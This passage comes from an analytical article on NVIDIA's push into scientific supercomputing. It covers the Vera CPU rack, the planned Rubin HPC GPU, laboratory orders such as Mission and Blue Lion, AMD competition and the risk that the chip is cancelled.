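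The CPU rack is the clearest sign that NVIDIA wants more of the traditional HPC market. NVIDIA aims the rack at "unaccelerated" programs, which have no GPU version. Many scientific codes have grown over decades, and moving one to GPUs can take a team years. Until now, a centre with such codes had little reason to buy anything from NVIDIA except networking.

In NVIDIA's tests, Vera delivered 1.9 times the performance of x86 CPUs and 2.4 times the performance per watt. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026) says the efficiency figure comes from OpenFOAM, a fluid dynamics program. If both figures come from the same runs, Vera used about a fifth less power than the x86 CPUs (1.9 divided by 2.4 is 0.79).

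The hardware site Phoronix ran its own tests of Vera against AMD and Intel systems. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках*, it compared a system with two Vera CPUs and 176 cores to two AMD systems, with 128 and 256 cores, and an Intel system with 256. The programs included OpenFOAM and WRF, a weather model. TweakPC's *NVIDIA* reports that Vera did especially well on programs that need a lot of memory, and credits its bandwidth of up to 1.2 terabytes a second. This result supports NVIDIA's basic claim and fits the roofline model.

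NVIDIA's lead may not last, because AMD is about to replace the CPUs in that comparison. Rißka's *HPE-Rack mit AMD Venice* describes a rack that holds 320 of AMD's next CPUs and can draw up to 400 kilowatts. It has 81,920 cores, nearly five times as many as the 16,896 in NVIDIA's rack. That ratio exaggerates AMD's advantage, because cores do little useful work while they wait for memory. But Vera racks start shipping in early 2027 and will compete with Venice from the beginning.

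Older programs may also need some work before they run well on Vera. *NVIDIA Vera* (Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith, 2026) describes its Olympus core as the first data-centre core NVIDIA has designed itself. NVIDIA claims that tuning a program for this core can make it up to 39% faster (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*). Lockwood's verdict after the conference was "Vera is fine", which seems about right for a good CPU in a competitive market.

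The CPU rack makes much less sense for a program that already runs on GPUs. Its 192 CPUs have a combined memory bandwidth of about 230 terabytes a second, while the 72 Rubin GPUs in an NVL72 rack have 1,584, almost seven times as much. NVIDIA can therefore sell the CPU rack to centres that can't use its GPUs yet, without giving other centres a reason to stop buying GPUs.

The science rack also needs little new engineering, so NVIDIA can serve a fairly small market with parts it already makes for a huge one. NVIDIA uses the same CPU in the sandbox rack and reuses the chassis, power supply and cooling from the NVL72. The main changes are fewer CPUs and a different network, InfiniBand, whose switches can add up numbers from many processors as the data passes through them. Simulations need these sums constantly, for instance to check whether the error has fallen far enough, while sandboxes mostly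 work independently.

The DGX Spark developer kit brings in customers with much smaller computing needs. A student can use NVIDIA's software to build an agent on this desktop machine and later move the agent to a supercomputer with NVIDIA GPUs without changing much.

The quantum work has almost nothing to do with agents. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and correcting those errors requires a conventional computer to process measurements quickly. IBM, NVIDIA and Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, plan to put NVIDIA's DGX B200 servers beside IBM's quantum computers. According to 24/7 Wall St., a new open-source layer also lets Slurm schedule quantum processors the way it schedules CPUs and GPUs. In related work with IBM and the Japanese institute RIKEN, accuracy rose 79-fold in a simulation of an iron-sulfur cluster, a group of atoms found in many enzymes, but that gain is hard to judge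 without knowing how inaccurate the earlier calculation was. The plan protects NVIDIA's sales if quantum computers ever take over some simulations, because they would still need GPUs beside them.

### The supercomputers on order

Six large machines show what laboratories are actually buying from NVIDIA:

| Machine | Laboratory | Size | In service | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Los Alamos | 2,300 standalone Vera CPUs plus GPU nodes | 2027 | Classified national security work |
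| Vision | Los Alamos | not given | 2027 | Open science, including agents |
| Veritas | Los Alamos | about 1,150 standalone Vera CPUs plus GPU nodes | arrives alongside the other two | Agents for science |
| Doudna | NERSC, California | not given | 2026 in the original plan | Simulation, AI and data from instruments |
| Blue Lion | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Germany | about 30 times the current system | 2027 | Simulation and surrogate models |
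| HLRE-5 | DKRZ, Germany | not given | 2028 | Climate science |

None of them uses Rubin HPC. The first five have Vera CPUs and ordinary Rubin GPUs, so they will test agentic HPC before the new chip exists. If agents at Los Alamos find good materials on a 2027 machine, that will strengthen NVIDIA's argument for more simulation, but it will also show that agents can do this work without a special simulation GPU.

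HLRE-5 will come too late for that because it enters service in the same year as Rubin HPC. Accounts of its hardware differ. NVIDIA says DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, chose Vera CPUs, while ServerNews' *В Германии появится суперкомпьютер на базе NVIDIA GB200 Grace Blackwell* has the older GB200 in its headline. Both could be right, because the French manufacturer Bull is building HLRE-5 on a modular design that can combine different kinds of node.

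Laboratories had already announced four of these orders, Doudna, Blue Lion, Mission and Vision, by the end of 2025, before NVIDIA started its agent campaign in March 2026. Only the Veritas order clearly resulted from that campaign. Veritas has half as many standalone CPUs as Mission, and Los Alamos intends it partly as a test of technologies for larger systems. NVIDIA's June summary of the orders didn't list agents among the uses for Doudna or Blue Lion.

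Los Alamos has tested early Vera CPUs against those in Crossroads, the machine that Mission will replace. Vera was seven times as fast on URSA workloads and more than three times as fast on Branson, a program that simulates how heat spreads as radiation. The comparison helps Los Alamos judge what it gains by replacing Crossroads, but it is less useful for judging Vera against its rivals, because Crossroads uses 56-core Intel CPUs from 2023.

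NVIDIA reports its larger gain, sevenfold, for URSA's agent workloads but does not explain what those workloads consisted of. An agent's language model usually runs on a GPU, so the figure probably covers the scripts and tools that run between calls to the model. Speeding up those steps that much could shorten a campaign very little. By Amdahl's law, if they took 10% of the time, the whole loop would run about 1.09 times as fast. The threefold gain on Branson is more informative for a scientist, since a long simulation can take up most of the loop's time.

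### Why a small market is worth pursuing

Scientific computing is tiny compared with NVIDIA's main business. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the three months to October 2025, or about $560 million a day. *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* (Helenius, 2026) gives the price of a new flagship European supercomputer in Finland as €387.8 million. Even at $1.20 to the euro, that is $465 million, less than a day of NVIDIA's data-centre sales. The revenue figure is a year old, and any growth since then would widen the gap.

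Mission's order of 2,300 standalone CPUs is also small compared with the 100-megawatt data centre that Coutand gives as an example of a customer for the same CPU. The order would fill nine of the 256-CPU racks that NVIDIA designed for AI sandboxes. If each rack drew 400 kilowatts, as much as HPE's dense AMD rack, all nine would need 3.6 megawatts.

NVIDIA still has good reasons to compete for laboratories, and the most important is software. CUDA-X libraries run only on NVIDIA GPUs, so a research group that builds its programs on them has to rewrite part of its code before it can buy from anyone else. If a centre plans to spend $400 million on a machine and moving its users' programs would cost $20 million, a rival has to offer the same performance for more than 5% less before the centre gains anything by switching.

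NVIDIA's free Nemotron models tie users to its GPUs less strongly than the tools around the models do. 24/7 Wall St. lists RIKEN and the biotechnology companies Terray and Therna among the groups building agents on Nemotron, but with suitable software they could run it on another company's GPUs. Once an agent's skills include calls to cuDSS or ALCHEMI, however, every campaign it runs needs an NVIDIA GPU.

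Scientists also benefit from this arrangement because they get well-tested routines for free, while NVIDIA recovers the cost through hardware sales. A laboratory can limit its dependence on NVIDIA by having agents call a general interface that works with several libraries, though it would probably lose some speed.

Coding agents could also make it easier for customers to leave NVIDIA. If an agent can translate a program from CUDA to AMD's equivalent and check the results, switching costs less. In the example above, cutting that cost from $20 million to $5 million would let a rival win with a price only 1.25% lower. NVIDIA therefore has a reason to get agents using its libraries before the agents become good at replacing those libraries.

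NVIDIA has another incentive to make this pitch, because governments pay for most of the largest scientific machines. A US executive order of November 2025 created the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for science. The order calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. NVIDIA and AMD have both signed agreements to take part. The department owns Los Alamos and funds NERSC, so a laboratory can more easily present a purchase as part of the programme if the supplier describes its hardware as ready for agents.

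The laboratories' interest in agents may still be sincere, since Los Alamos was developing URSA on a machine it already had. But when a government programme calls for agents, both the buyer and the seller have reason to use the word loosely, so a count of announcements will overstate how many simulations agents run.

### Competition for the laboratories

AMD is NVIDIA's most serious rival here. Finland's LUMI-AI will use AMD accelerators, according to *Supercalculateurs : le géant français Bull décroche un contrat à 400 millions d'euros* (Rahmoune, 2026). Bull is due to deliver it in 2027. Bull also builds HLRE-5 with NVIDIA's chips, so a centre can get either supplier's chips from the same manufacturer.

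In the United States, Oak Ridge chose AMD's MI430X in 2025 for Discovery, the successor to Frontier, with delivery planned for 2028. AMD promises that the MI430X will have six times Rubin's native FP64 speed. Without Rubin HPC, NVIDIA would have entered the next such contest with emulation and a GPU designed mainly for AI. Now it can at least tell laboratories that a simulation chip is coming in 2028, the same year as Discovery.

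Procurement schedules help explain why NVIDIA announced a 2028 product so early and with so few specifications. DKRZ's contract with Bull for a machine due in 2028 became public in October 2026. A centre that wants a new supercomputer in 2028 or 2029 has to start comparing chips about now. By announcing Rubin HPC at SC26, NVIDIA gives such a centre a reason to wait before committing to AMD, even though it can't yet compare the two companies' chips on FP64, price or power.

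Talk of agents does little to set NVIDIA apart, because other sellers use it too. Google Cloud's pitch at the conference combined HPC with AI agents and promised a shorter "time to discovery". Four days earlier, Lenovo had announced new servers for AI and HPC. Hartware's *Neue Infrastruktur von Lenovo für KI-gestütztes HPC* (2026) quotes Lenovo citing autonomous agents as one reason customers need more powerful systems. Those servers use AMD's new CPUs, but Lenovo will also sell NVIDIA's Vera rack, so it can make much the same argument for either company's hardware.

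Google's business differs from NVIDIA's because it rents computing by the hour, which suits an agent that needs 500 GPUs one day and none the next. A laboratory that buys its own machine wants to keep it constantly busy. If agents make demand for simulation more irregular, some of the growth NVIDIA expects could go to cloud companies. NVIDIA would still profit when those companies buy its GPUs, but it would profit less from Google, which also designs its own AI chips.

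### A return to science, or an AI sales message?

The launch can be read as NVIDIA's return to scientific computing after years of designing chips for AI. The hardware supports this reading. Rubin HPC has more general-purpose cores and a feature for scattered data, neither of which is a priority for language models. The Vera rack is for programs unrelated to AI, and when Buck introduced it, he talked about large datasets, memory and networking, and didn't mention agents. NVIDIA also put native FP64 in the headline of its June announcement, which suggests it is still interested in traditional simulation.

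Developing a new chip would also be an expensive way to promote the agentic HPC slogan, since NVIDIA could have used the GPUs it already sells, as it did in Hamburg.

The other reading is that NVIDIA has applied its AI sales message to a conventional simulation chip. The order of its announcements fits this reading well, since NVIDIA developed the language of agents for AI data centres and then used it for science, with the same platform and some of the same phrases. It has not announced any feature of Rubin HPC that would help an agent more than a person, such as faster starts for short trial jobs or a way to pause a simulation while the agent checks it. Even so, ServerNews put AI agents in the headline of its report on the launch, so the message reached at least part of the audience.

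The first reading explains why NVIDIA would make the chip, and the second explains how the company describes it. AMD's success with laboratories and years of complaints about FP64 are enough to explain a new simulation GPU, even without agents. The talk of agents gives NVIDIA a reason to expect growth in a market that would otherwise look small and mature. It also connects the chip to the business investors care about most.

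Agents do run simulations, and some laboratories want machines for them, which weakens the second reading. The 13,712 jobs in the Toronto search were real, although NVIDIA researchers took part in it. The message is better described as a forecast, and NVIDIA profits if customers act on it before anyone knows whether it is true.

How much of a return this is also depends on the chip's final specifications. It would be a real change of direction if the chip had several times the native FP64 of today's Rubin, but mostly a modest improvement under a new name if it had 50,000 cores and about the same FP64 and memory bandwidth as now. HardverFokusz's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reports that the chip has eight places for stacks of HBM, the fast memory beside a GPU, which is the same number as the current Rubin. If that is right, any increase in bandwidth would have to come from faster stacks,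 not additional ones.

### The risk in a chip two years away

NVIDIA sometimes cancels announced products. In September 2025, it introduced Rubin CPX, a GPU for the stage when a model reads a very long prompt before it starts writing an answer, and planned to release it at the end of 2026. By March 2026, Rubin CPX was missing from the list of seven Vera Rubin chips, which included a new inference chip, the Groq 3 LPU. HardverFokusz reports that NVIDIA confirmed the cancellation at SC26, where it also announced Rubin HPC.

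NVIDIA dropped Rubin CPX about 14 months after announcing it, even though the chip was for the company's largest market. Rubin HPC has a smaller market and a longer wait before release. If memory or manufacturing capacity runs short in 2028, NVIDIA will earn more by using what it has for AI chips. But AI customers could use other NVIDIA chips instead of Rubin CPX, while a laboratory that needs more native FP64 would have to go to AMD. By cancelling Rubin HPC, NVIDIA would therefore give up business it has just said it wants.

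NVIDIA announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, four days before the launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, reports that the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, stepped in while the board looked for a successor. NVIDIA went ahead with its SC26 announcements, but a permanent successor could still review a product that won't bring in revenue for two years.

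In the legal notes to its March announcement, NVIDIA warns that many of the products described "will be offered on a when-and-if-available basis", and that it alone decides the timing. Such wording is standard for a listed company, but it means a centre can't treat 2028 as a promised date.

A centre can protect itself with a contract that ties payment to how fast its own programs run on the delivered machine and lets it take another chip if Rubin HPC is late. Los Alamos doesn't need a clause about Rubin HPC for its Mission machine, which uses chips that NVIDIA already makes.
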